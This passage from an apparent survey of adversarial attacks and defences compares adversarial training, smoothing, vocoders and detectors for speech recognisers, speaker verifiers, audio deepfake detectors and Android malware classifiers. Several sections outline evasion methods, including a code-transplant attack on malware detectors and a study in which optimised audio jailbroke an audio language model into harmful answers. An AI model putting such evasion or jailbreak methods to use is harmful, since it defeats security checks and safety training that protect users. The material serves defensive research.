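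If each training step included a 3,000-step attack, a training run that normally takes a day would take about eight years. An attack that must work over the air can require even more computation. The loudspeaker, echoes and microphone all alter the perturbation, so an attacker may average the gradient over many simulated rooms. Using ten rooms takes about ten times as much computation at each attack step.

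Some attacks still work when the audio is played aloud. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings. They tested only three speakers, indoors and at a fixed volume.

### Early adversarial training for noisy speech

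The first use of adversarial training in speech recognition was meant to help models handle ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify each frame into one of about 2,000 small sound units. Other components turned these units into words, so the loss covered single frames rather than a whole transcript. The researchers used FGSM, a single-step attack, to change the features rather than the waveform. For each batch, they updated the network on the original features, moved every feature up or down by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and updated the network again on the changed features.

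One speech recognition approach combined adversarial training with teacher-student training. A teacher network learned from clean recordings, and a student network received noisy versions of the same sentences. The student learned to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

Their main test was Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise and recordings from different microphones.

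| Training on Aurora-4 (Sun and colleagues) | WER |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.05% |
| Adversarial examples | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student with random changes | 9.48% |
| Teacher-student with adversarial examples | 8.50% |

The combination reduced errors by 23%. Random changes of the same size hardly helped, so the direction of the change mattered. Adversarial examples alone raised the word error rate on clean speech from 3.21% to 3.51%. Gains on CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, were only about 5%. The results show that adversarial examples can be useful data augmentation, but none of these tests included an attack, so they don't show that the recogniser resists one.

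### Noise augmentation and multi-task training

Adding ordinary noise to the training data takes much less computation than running an attack at each training step. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested whether it also protects against attacks that force a chosen transcript. They trained four types of recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They trained one version of each type without augmentation, one with speed changes, and one with speed changes, background noise and echo.

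They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for up to 3,000 steps with full access to each model. The table compares no augmentation with the full mixture. Its last column gives the ratio of the speech's loudest peak to the perturbation's, so a lower number means the attacker needed more noise.

| Recogniser (Pizzi and colleagues) | WER on noisy speech | Forced transcripts | Peak ratio, decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
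| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 |

Noise augmentation clearly helps speech recognition models handle noise but protects them only slightly against attacks, although Pizzi and colleagues conclude that it improves adversarial robustness and should be routine. Even where augmentation helped most, the attack made the model output the attacker's exact sentence for 74% of recordings, with a perturbation about one and a half times as large as without augmentation. On the transformer, the attack first succeeded after an average of about 20 steps, with or without augmentation.

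For wav2vec 2.0, speed changes alone lowered the peak ratio to 29.6 decibels, but adding noise and echo brought it back to 35.4. This is also hard to explain if noise makes the difference.

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, tried another low-compute alternative, training one encoder for several tasks at once. They fine-tuned a recogniser with both a CTC output and an attention decoder, and added a classifier that distinguished American from Indian accents. They attacked it with up to 2,000 steps of targeted PGD and measured WER against the attacker's target sentence, so a higher WER is better for the defender.

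| WER against the attacker's sentence (Das and Chau) | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CTC alone | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| Decoder alone | 93.4% | 49.8% |
| CTC and decoder, both used for transcription | 61.6% | 20.4% |
| CTC, decoder and accents, only the decoder used | 100.7% | 67.0% |

Training on all three tasks made it harder for an attacker to force a chosen transcript, but only when the finished system ignored its CTC output. Otherwise, the attacker could control the combined result through CTC, the system's weakest part. Das and Chau attribute this weakness to CTC's tendency to give very confident scores.

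The protection kept falling as the number of steps rose, though the decline was slowing by 2,000 steps. The attacker's sentences were also *lorem ipsum*, meaningless Latin-like text, and it may be harder to make an English recogniser output this than an ordinary command. The method takes far less computation than adversarial training and did not reduce accuracy on clean speech, but these results do not show that it stops a determined attacker.

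### Attacks that transfer from public models

Olivier and Raj's 2022 study tested seven undefended recognisers and found that newer designs were not consistently safer. The Carlini–Wagner attack made every transformer and wav2vec 2.0 model output the attacker's chosen sentence, at signal-to-noise ratios of 32 to 40 decibels. On an older recurrent network with an attention decoder, it succeeded in 66% of cases and needed much louder noise, at a ratio of 14 decibels. But PGD did more damage to recurrent networks than to transformers. Olivier and Raj suggest that deeper networks may partly hide their gradients, which would make a single attack an unreliable test of robustness.

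Perturbations that force a transcript on one recogniser had almost never worked on another, even when the two differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Olivier and Raj also found an exception among wav2vec 2.0 models. These models first learn general speech features from unlabelled recordings, which is known as self-supervised pre-training, and developers then fine-tune the same public model for their own purposes. When Olivier and Raj made forced-transcript perturbations on one fine-tuned model and played them to another, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. For most other pairs of models it was above 85%.

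An attack by Olivier and Raj needed no transcript. It altered recordings to move the public model's internal features as far as possible from their original values. At 20 decibels, this raised the WER of two fine-tuned models to 82% and 96%. A larger wav2vec 2.0 model, which did not share their starting weights, stayed below 10%. Shared weights therefore seem to explain most of the danger. There is weaker evidence that self-supervised pre-training itself also matters. Attacks that forced a chosen transcript transferred partially from the large model to a smaller one, with a WER of 63%, but hardly at all in the opposite direction.

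### Adversarial training of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Direct evidence on adversarial training of modern speech recognisers comes mainly from two studies published in 2026. Both tested the trained models against attacks meant to ruin the transcript, but not against attacks meant to produce a sentence chosen by the attacker. Their main attacks used a public model instead of the defended model's own weights.

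In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and the multilingual recogniser MMS on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They used the public models to make perturbations at a limit of 27 decibels, or about 4.5% of the speech's amplitude. These raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. In a separate test, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish speech lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

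Standard adversarial training, with perturbations made against the model as it learned, reduced the average WER under attack to 42.8%. It also raised the WER on clean speech to 20.3%. Nafez and colleagues argue that this training demands too much of a recogniser, which has to resist every possible perturbation while choosing each of many tokens from a large vocabulary. Their own method concentrates on perturbations that are likely to transfer:

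1. Keep a frozen copy of the public model.
2. For about half of the training examples, make the perturbation with PGD against the frozen copy.
3. For the others, follow a mixture of gradients from the frozen copy and the model in training. The mixture starts mostly with the frozen copy and ends with equal shares.
4. Update the model to lower L(clean) + 4 · L(attacked) + 2.5 · D, where D is the distance between the model's features for the attacked recording and the frozen copy's features for the clean one.

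This lowered the average WER to 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. But an attacker who knows the method could train a similar model on other recordings and attack that one instead. The table shows average WER for three models in Polish and Portuguese, including under this adaptive attack.

| Fine-tuning (averages from Nafez and colleagues' results) | Clean | Attack made on public model | Attack made on a similar defended model |
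|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | – |
| Adversarial, frozen public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Frozen public model plus standard adversarial | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

A model trained only on perturbations made against the public model does very well against the same kind of perturbation, as expected, but the adaptive attack more than doubles its WER. Adding standard adversarial training reverses only about a third of that increase, and the full method's WER is about two points lower still. An attacker with the defended model's weights could raise WER at least as much, so 43% is the more useful estimate of what this training achieves, though it may still be too favourable.

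Liao and colleagues tested four adversarially trained versions of a smaller Whisper model on English. All the attacks ran for 50 steps on the undefended public model. Two of them refine PGD's gradient to help perturbations transfer to other models. The last attack changes the internal features of a speech network and synthesises a new waveform from them, so the new waveform does not have to stay close to the original.

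| WER on LibriSpeech (Liao and colleagues) | Undefended | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| PGD with momentum and smoother gradients | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Changes to speech features | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

The training worsened results on clean speech by only about one point and almost cancelled the effect of plain PGD. However, the perturbations were made against an undefended model and had to transfer, and those that transferred better did much more harm. The method gave almost no protection against changes to speech features, although the altered recordings were still clear enough for people to transcribe with errors in only 5.5% of the words. Robust image classifiers are also weak against types of image changes that their training did not cover.

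A few researchers have applied a related method to audio language models, which answer spoken questions. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio to refuse harmful requests even when a one-step attack disturbed its internal representations. The attack used during training did not alter the waveform. When three seconds of adversarially optimised sound followed each request, the model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, compared with 26% after ordinary safety training. With twelve seconds of sound, the rate was 33%, compared with 90%. These figures do not measure transcription accuracy.

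### Smoothing, vocoders and codecs

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the recording before the recogniser processes it, to try to drown out the adversarial perturbation. An image classifier can repeat this many times and take a majority vote. With speech, 100 noisy copies can produce 100 different transcripts, leaving no majority. Olivier and Raj (2021) instead aligned 16 transcripts and voted on each word separately. They also fine-tuned the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy recordings.

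The attack accounted for the defence by averaging gradients over 16 random copies. It could still force a transcript, but only with much more noise.

| DeepSpeech2 (Olivier and Raj, 2021) | Clean WER | SNR of the successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 27 decibels |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 decibels |
| Smoothing, less noise | 11% | 14 decibels |
| Smoothing, more noise | 14% | 8 decibels |

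The attacker needed about 4.5 times the amplitude against the weaker smoothing, and nine times against the stronger one, compared with no defence. At 8 decibels, the perturbation is plainly audible. This is better evidence of protection against forced transcripts than there is for noise augmentation or adversarial training, but the test used only 100 recordings and an old recogniser. The defence also has to transcribe every recording 16 times.

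A vocoder defence converts the recording into a spectrogram and synthesises a new waveform from it, which may discard the perturbation. Żelasko and colleagues tested a neural vocoder called WaveGAN on two recognisers against an attack that hides its noise from human listeners.

| WER (Żelasko and colleagues) | Clean | Attacked, against spoken words | Attacked, against attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
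| DeepSpeech2 | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech2, noise training and vocoder | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attack includes the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso transformer | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, noise training and vocoder | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The attacker ignored the vocoder in the test that gave Espresso's 15.8%, so that figure may overstate its robustness. When Żelasko and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2 and its vocoder together, the transcript was again almost entirely wrong, although the attack still failed to produce the attacker's chosen sentence. The attack ran for at most 125 steps, while other forced-transcript attacks use thousands, so a longer one might have succeeded. The researchers did not run the joint attack on Espresso because it required too much computation.

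Neural audio codecs, which compress speech into a sequence of entries from learned tables, also block the gradient when they choose the nearest entry. Prescott and colleagues first used an attack that ignored this step when computing gradients. At the budget where PGD had raised Whisper's WER to 76.8%, three codecs kept it at about 7%. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted average of several, which let useful gradients through. This attack raised the WER substantially at most compression settings and largely removed the advantage of the setting that had looked best. They did not tune the attack to each codec, so an attacker who did could probably cause more errors.

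## Speaker verification and fake-voice detection

A bank that lets customers verify their identity by voice usually needs two systems. A speaker verifier checks whether the voice belongs to the customer. A spoofing countermeasure checks whether the audio is genuine speech or a fake, such as synthetic speech, one person's voice converted into another's, or a replayed recording.

The verifier needs an earlier recording of the customer, which the bank collects at enrolment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, describe how it compares this with a new recording. A network g turns the acoustic features of each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar whenever the same person speaks. A function S then measures how similar the two embeddings are:

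score = S(g(enrolled), g(test))

The system accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. A countermeasure also produces a score and has a threshold, but it needs no enrolled recording.

Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine attempts the system rejects equals the share of false attempts it accepts. Suppose five genuine attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five false attempts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, the system rejects one genuine attempt and accepts one false attempt, so the EER is 20%. Random guessing gives 50%. An attack can push the EER above 50%, and up to 100% if every false attempt scores above every genuine one.

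### Fooling one system or both

An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the test recording to maximise

k · S(g(enrolled), g(test + δ))

Here k is 1 when an impostor wants to be accepted and −1 when the attacker wants to lock out the real customer. In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used five small gradient steps on the acoustic features to raise a verifier's equal error rate from 6.0% to 95.0%.

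Fooling the verifier is not enough if a countermeasure also checks the recording. An attacker who starts from a synthetic copy of the customer's voice has to make it sound genuine to the countermeasure without losing the resemblance that satisfies the verifier. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) introduced a joint loss for this purpose. In outline, such a loss has the form

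L = L_countermeasure(x + δ, "genuine") + λ · L_verifier(x + δ, customer)

where x is the synthetic recording and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The attack works directly on the waveform, and the study also carried it out over a telephone network.

An attack aimed only at the speaker verifier or only at the fake-voice detector can leave the other working. *Malacopula* (2024) describes a filter that makes fake voices much more likely to fool three speaker verifiers. The filter also lowers speech quality, and the fake-voice detector AASIST could still detect the filtered fakes under controlled conditions.

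Verification also differs from ordinary classification because its users are not in the training data. Developers commonly train the network to tell a fixed group of speakers apart, then discard its final layer and use its embeddings to compare new speakers. Adversarial training can lower the classification loss on attacked recordings of the training speakers, but this doesn't guarantee that a new impostor's embedding will stay far from a new customer's. A fake-voice detector has only two classes, genuine and fake, but it faces a similar problem when an attacker uses a speech synthesiser absent from its training data.

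### Adversarial training of countermeasures

The ASVspoof challenges provide the standard data for fake-voice detectors, known as countermeasures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, built three networks modelled on strong entries to the 2019 challenge and attacked them with PGD. The equal error rate (EER) rose from 3.9–6.2% to 87–93%. Five listeners did no better than chance at telling the attacked recordings from the originals.

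Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) then tried to defend two such networks in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*. One was SENet, a residual network that learns how much weight to give each feature channel, and the other resembled VGG, an older image classifier. The input to both was the first 600 frames of a recording's log power spectrum, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The attack changed this spectrum in ten steps of 0.5, up to a limit of 5.

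Wu and colleagues first trained each network on clean recordings, then switched to adversarial training on attacked recordings only. They also tested spatial smoothing, which needs no retraining. It replaces each value in the spectrum with the mean, median or Gaussian-weighted average of its neighbours.

| Accuracy (Wu and colleagues, 2020) | SENet, ordinary | SENet, adversarially trained | VGG, ordinary | VGG, adversarially trained |
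|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.97% | 99.75% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| PGD | 48.32% | 92.40% | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| PGD, then median filter | 82.00% | 93.74% | 92.72% | 98.96% |
| PGD, then mean filter | 82.39% | 93.76% | 93.95% | 99.24% |

Adversarial training restored accuracy under attack almost to its clean level with practically no downside. Smoothing greatly helped the ordinary networks but added little to the adversarially trained ones. The Gaussian filter made the adversarially trained networks worse, lowering SENet's accuracy from 92.40% to 83.72%.

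These figures probably overstate the robustness. The attacker did not know about the filters, so the results with smoothing do not measure robustness to an adaptive attack. Wu and colleagues also do not say whether they made new adversarial examples against the retrained networks or reused those made against the ordinary ones.

The attack looks weak. A strong attack on a two-class network should bring accuracy close to zero, but the ordinary SENet still got 48% right. One possible reason is that the published algorithm undoes any step that fails to lower the loss on the wrong label. Because the algorithm has no randomness, it would then repeat the same failed step and make no further progress.

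The test data were also easy, because Wu and colleagues tested on the development set, whose fakes come from the same kinds of synthesiser as the training data. Liu and colleagues' undefended networks had an EER of at most 0.05% on that set, but 3.9% to 6.2% on the evaluation set, which contains fakes from other synthesisers. The loss of clean accuracy, negligible on the development set, may therefore be larger on unfamiliar fakes.

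### Adversarial training of speaker recognisers

The best evidence on recognising speakers comes from closed-set identification, in which the network chooses among the speakers in its training data. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) used 251 speakers from LibriSpeech. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) presents a modified method from the same group. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also used 251 LibriSpeech speakers and combined adversarial training with changes to the input.

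All three attacked the waveform directly, changing each sample by at most 0.002, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. They trained with ten-step PGD. PGD reduced every undefended network to 0%.

| Accuracy among 251 speakers | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | 94% | 92% | 43% (100 steps) |
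| Pal and colleagues, ordinary PGD training | 99.6% | 97.3% | 75.6% (40 steps) |
| Pal and colleagues, hybrid method | 99.6% | 97.7% | 78.8% (40 steps) |
| Chen and colleagues | 99.1% | 95.7% | 53.8% (100 steps) |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 3.5 points. Training on single-step FGSM examples was much less effective: accuracy under PGD was 0% in the study by Jati and colleagues and 9.6% in the one by Pal and colleagues. Adding white noise to the training data also left accuracy under PGD at 0%.

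The hybrid method of Pal and colleagues changes the inner attack. Ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which can produce a perturbation so closely tied to the speaker's label that the network learns to read the label from the perturbation. The hybrid attack raises the sum of three losses:

- The cross-entropy loss on the correct speaker.
- A feature-scattering loss, which measures how far the attack has moved a whole batch of recordings in the network's output space. It uses no labels.
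- A margin loss, based on the gap between the correct speaker's score and that of the most similar wrong speaker.

This improved accuracy under 40-step PGD by 3.3 points. The choice of test attack matters, because a network trained on feature scattering alone kept 96.5% accuracy under a feature-scattering attack but only 32.5% under a 40-step attack on the margin.

The results of this group's two studies differ by much more than the hybrid method's gain. Ordinary PGD training gave 43% in one study and 75.6% in the other, with the same dataset, network design and perturbation limit. Jati and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, while Pal and colleagues trained for 200 with a different optimiser. The tests also used different numbers of attack steps, but this hardly matters because Pal and colleagues found stable accuracy between 10 and 100 steps. A developer would apparently gain more from a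 better training schedule than from a more elaborate inner attack.

Jati and colleagues also tested a Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. It reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 9%, and they concluded that the defence did not work against ℓ2 attacks. But the attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so the loudness it needs is more informative than the accuracy it leaves. Chen and colleagues found that such an attack still reduced their adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%, but the perturbation needed almost nine times the amplitude, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 56 to 37 decibels. The training therefore did provide some protection.

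Adversarial training provided no protection against Kenansville, an attack that alters speech by signal processing without using gradients. Accuracy was 0.03% with or without adversarial training, and adding Kenansville examples to the training did not help much.

None of these studies tested an adversarially trained verifier on new speakers. Chen and colleagues expect similar results for verification, but they base this on earlier attacks on undefended systems, so it remains an assumption for adversarial training.

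### Input transformations under adaptive attack

Chen and colleagues tested 22 ways of transforming a recording or its features before recognition, including filters, added noise and audio compression. They first applied these to an undefended recogniser with ten enrolled speakers. When the attacker ignored the defence, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 81.2% with added noise and 67.2% with rounded audio samples.

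They then adapted the attack to transformations with random elements by averaging the gradient over many random draws. For transformations that block the gradient, such as rounding, they applied the real transformation when running the model but calculated the gradient as though the transformation had left its input unchanged. Most of the defences became ineffective against attackers with full access. For example, accuracy with variable-rate AAC compression fell by 70 points under a Carlini–Wagner attack that needed at most about 60% more amplitude than before.

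The apparent robustness of constant-bit-rate compression may be gradient masking. Chen and colleagues found that this compression changes the audio too much for their gradient approximation to work, and said that an attacker would need a better one. Neural audio codecs had protected Whisper in the same way until Prescott and colleagues found a usable gradient.

Adding a transformation to adversarial training did not always help either. Smoothing the waveform or lowering its sampling rate reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD from 53.8% to about 43% or 44%. The exception was feature compression, which clusters similar frames from a random start and replaces each cluster with its average. Adversarial training with this step reached 97.8% accuracy on clean recordings and 85.5% under PGD, even though the attack averaged over 50 random draws.

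The second figure, 85.5%, is not a safe estimate of the combined defence's robustness. When Chen and colleagues tuned the attack further, the defence's advantage over adversarial training alone shrank from about 32 points to 13.6. The network also kept 96% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. An unbounded attack should almost always succeed eventually, so this one had evidently failed to cope with the defence's randomness. The combined defence may still be better than adversarial training alone, and it made attacks take about a hundred times as much computation.

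### Detecting the perturbation instead

A separate detector can reject attacked recordings without retraining the speaker verifier. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish attacked recordings from untouched ones. They generated attacks against three verifiers that used different embedding methods, and they trained and tested the detector on different speakers.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Detector's EER |
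|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign steps | The same method | 0.18% |
| Gradient-sign steps, one verifier | The same method, another verifier | 6.27% at worst |
| Gradient-sign steps | Saliency-map attack | 50.55% |
| Saliency-map attack | Gradient-sign steps | 10.15% |
| Both methods | Gradient-sign steps / saliency-map attack | 0.46% / 0.92% |

The detector worked well on attacks made against a verifier it had not encountered. But when trained only on gradient-sign steps, which change every feature value, it did no better than guessing against a saliency-map attack, which changes one value at a time. Training on both methods solved this problem, but only for those two methods. Training on weak perturbations prepared the detector for stronger ones, but not the reverse. Li and colleagues did not test an attack designed to fool the verifier and the detector together, which an informed attacker would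 try.

Wu and colleagues (2021) made a similar objection to adversarial training, arguing that the developer must know which attack algorithm an attacker will choose. The results on speaker recognition only partly support this. PGD-trained networks also resisted other algorithms that worked within the same limit. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, accuracy stayed above 85% under two attacks that could only query the network. Training failed against attacks that altered the audio in a different way, such as Kenansville.

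Wu and colleagues proposed cleaning recordings with networks trained to reconstruct damaged speech, and detecting attacks by how the verifier's score changed after cleaning. The method detected attacks from three algorithms with around 80% accuracy, without being trained on any of them. The attacks they tested generally used the gradient of the verifier alone, so an adaptive attack could be more effective.

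### Audio deepfake detectors since ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest challenge, the first in the series to include adversarial attacks. Seven of its 16 evaluation attacks add filters to fake speech, using Malafide to fool the countermeasure, Malacopula to fool the verifier, or both. The training and development sets contain none of these attacks, so entrants who used only the official data had no examples of the filters to train on. No speaker appears in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets.

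AASIST, which had performed well on earlier challenges, had an EER of 29.1%. The best entry using only the official data reached 8.6%, and the best using outside data reached 2.6%. Most of the strongest entries using outside data relied on features from self-supervised speech models. *QBFF* (2026) reports 4.7% and 5.4% for two recent detectors that also build on a self-supervised speech model.

These scores combine all the attacks, so they do not measure adversarial robustness separately. Every entrant also faced the same fixed recordings rather than an attack designed against its own system. The results are better evidence that large-scale pre-training helps detectors recognize unfamiliar fakes, a long-standing weakness. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) concludes from successive ASVspoof challenges that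 detectors learn cues specific to their training data.

A second track required systems to check both the speaker and the authenticity of the speech. In the organisers' baseline, adding the fake-voice detector AASIST to a speaker verifier only improved the score from 0.69 to 0.68 on an error measure where lower is better. The best entry scored 0.08.

Uddin, Farooq and Malik tested adversarial training more directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). They attacked 12 detectors on five datasets. For the six detectors that take raw waveforms as input, PGD raised the average equal error rate (EER) from 30% to 87%. Random noise raised it to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Noise that barely affects a speech recogniser can evidently hide the faint traces that a deepfake detector relies on.

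Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the better detectors on examples from several attacks, with randomly chosen strengths. After retraining, the average equal error rate under attack was 28% for the two waveform detectors and 18% for the two that read spectrograms. Before retraining, the same detectors averaged 24% and 17% on unattacked recordings. This is a large recovery, but an average over many attacks can hide one that still works. They also do not say whether they designed new attacks against the retrained detectors.

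Other recent work suggests that the problem remains unsolved. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes current detectors as highly vulnerable to perturbations, and those that fool one detector often fool others. *SHIELD* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training helps, particularly when the attacks adapt to the detector as it learns, but it also cites a generative-network attack that reduced the accuracy of advanced detectors to almost zero.

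Resemble AI uses a slower form of adversarial training for its commercial detector. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, search for combinations of everyday changes, such as compression, echo, background noise and simulated internet calls, that make the detector give the wrong answer while the speech stays clear and the speaker recognisable. The company then retrains the detector on what the search finds. Anyone with ordinary audio software could make these changes, so they are closer to what a typical fraudster would do than a gradient attack with full access to the network. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, similarly report that adversarial perturbations often fail when played through a loudspeaker, whereas cloned voices work without any access to the model.

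## Malware classifiers that read feature lists

Many malware classifiers receive only a long list of yes-or-no facts about a program, which a separate tool extracts from the program file.

The best-known feature list for Android apps is DREBIN. Without running the app, a tool records features such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Each possible feature has a fixed place in a vector, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The original collection of 129,013 apps produced 545,333 features, according to *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). Researchers often keep only the 10,000 most frequent or most distinctive. A list for Windows programs may record calls to the operating system, and one for PDFs may record metadata, keywords and document structure.

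Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the vectors the feature space and the real files the problem space. In image classification, gradients can be traced back to the pixels, but a feature extractor for programs has no gradient and no inverse. Different apps can share a vector, and some vectors match no app. An attacker can therefore use gradients to find features that would make malware look harmless, but not to learn how to edit the code to produce them, or whether any edit could. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a recent Android competition that scores detectors separately against attacks in each space.

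### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real files:

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. For programs, this often means only adding code, since removing it might break something.
- Preserved semantics means that the program still does what it did before. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
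- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the file would take it for an ordinary one.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

The 2016 attack on DREBIN features met only some of these conditions. It only added entries to the app's manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components. The malware kept working, but a defender could strip out permissions that no code uses.

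Even a valid edit rarely changes only the intended features. If z is the original file, T the sequence of edits and φ the feature extractor, the new vector is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x holds the original features and δ the change the attacker wanted. The remainder, η, consists of side-effect features, which come along because the file would not work without them. They follow no gradient, so they can help the attack or spoil it. For pixel changes, η is zero.

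Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack on the feature vector also exists. A successful attack on the feature vector guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every allowed change to the vector exactly. Attackers can do this with pixels but not always with programs.

### An app with five features

DREBIN's original classifier is linear. It adds the weights of an app's features and labels the app as malware if the total is zero or more, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) explains. Suppose there are only five features, and a malicious app has two of them.

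| Feature | Weight | Original | Gradient step of 0.48 | Two features added | App that can exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 1.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the phone number | 0.6 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows a map | −1.3 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a photo gallery | −1.0 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests the location | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 2.0 | −0.06 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

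The gradient step lowers the score below zero, but it produces fractional values that no real app can have, such as 0.52 for sending text messages. Rounding each value to the nearest whole number restores the original app and its score of 2.0, so the attack fails.

An attacker who could delete features would remove the text messages and add the gallery, giving a score of −0.4. But if the malware makes its money by sending texts, removing them would break it. If the attacker can only add features, the three absent features allow 2³ = 8 vectors, including the original. One of these, the app with a map and a gallery but no location request, evades detection.

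Suppose the map code does not work without the location. Then no working app can have two of the eight vectors, including the one that evades detection. The other six all score 0.2 or more, so the classifier is already robust for this app, even though an add-only attack on the vector succeeds. Training against that attack would guard against a file that nobody can build, but it would make the classifier give less weight to maps and galleries and might cause false alarms on harmless apps.

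### A real attack on Android detectors

With thousands of features to choose from, attackers have more room. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working code from harmless apps into malware:

1. Choose the 500 features that most strongly suggest a harmless app.
2. For each, cut up to five pieces of code out of harmless apps, along with everything the code needs to work.
3. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discard any piece that would raise the malware score overall.
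4. Add the most helpful pieces to the malware until the classifier changes its answer. No piece may add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.
5. Put the new code behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but that analysis tools find hard to resolve.

They tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the classifier had detected, except those on which the transplanting tool crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

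The attack was just as successful against Sec-SVM, a linear classifier that spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but adding them was easy. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary classifier. Sec-SVM does not use adversarial training, but the result suggests that counting changed features can overstate the robustness of any defence.

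### Adversarial training with bits instead of pixels

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences on two malware datasets and found that every defence except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, had already adapted the min-max problem to feature lists. They replaced the pixel budget with the set of vectors that keep every original feature:

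S(x) = { x̄ ∈ {0,1}^m : x ∧ x̄ = x }

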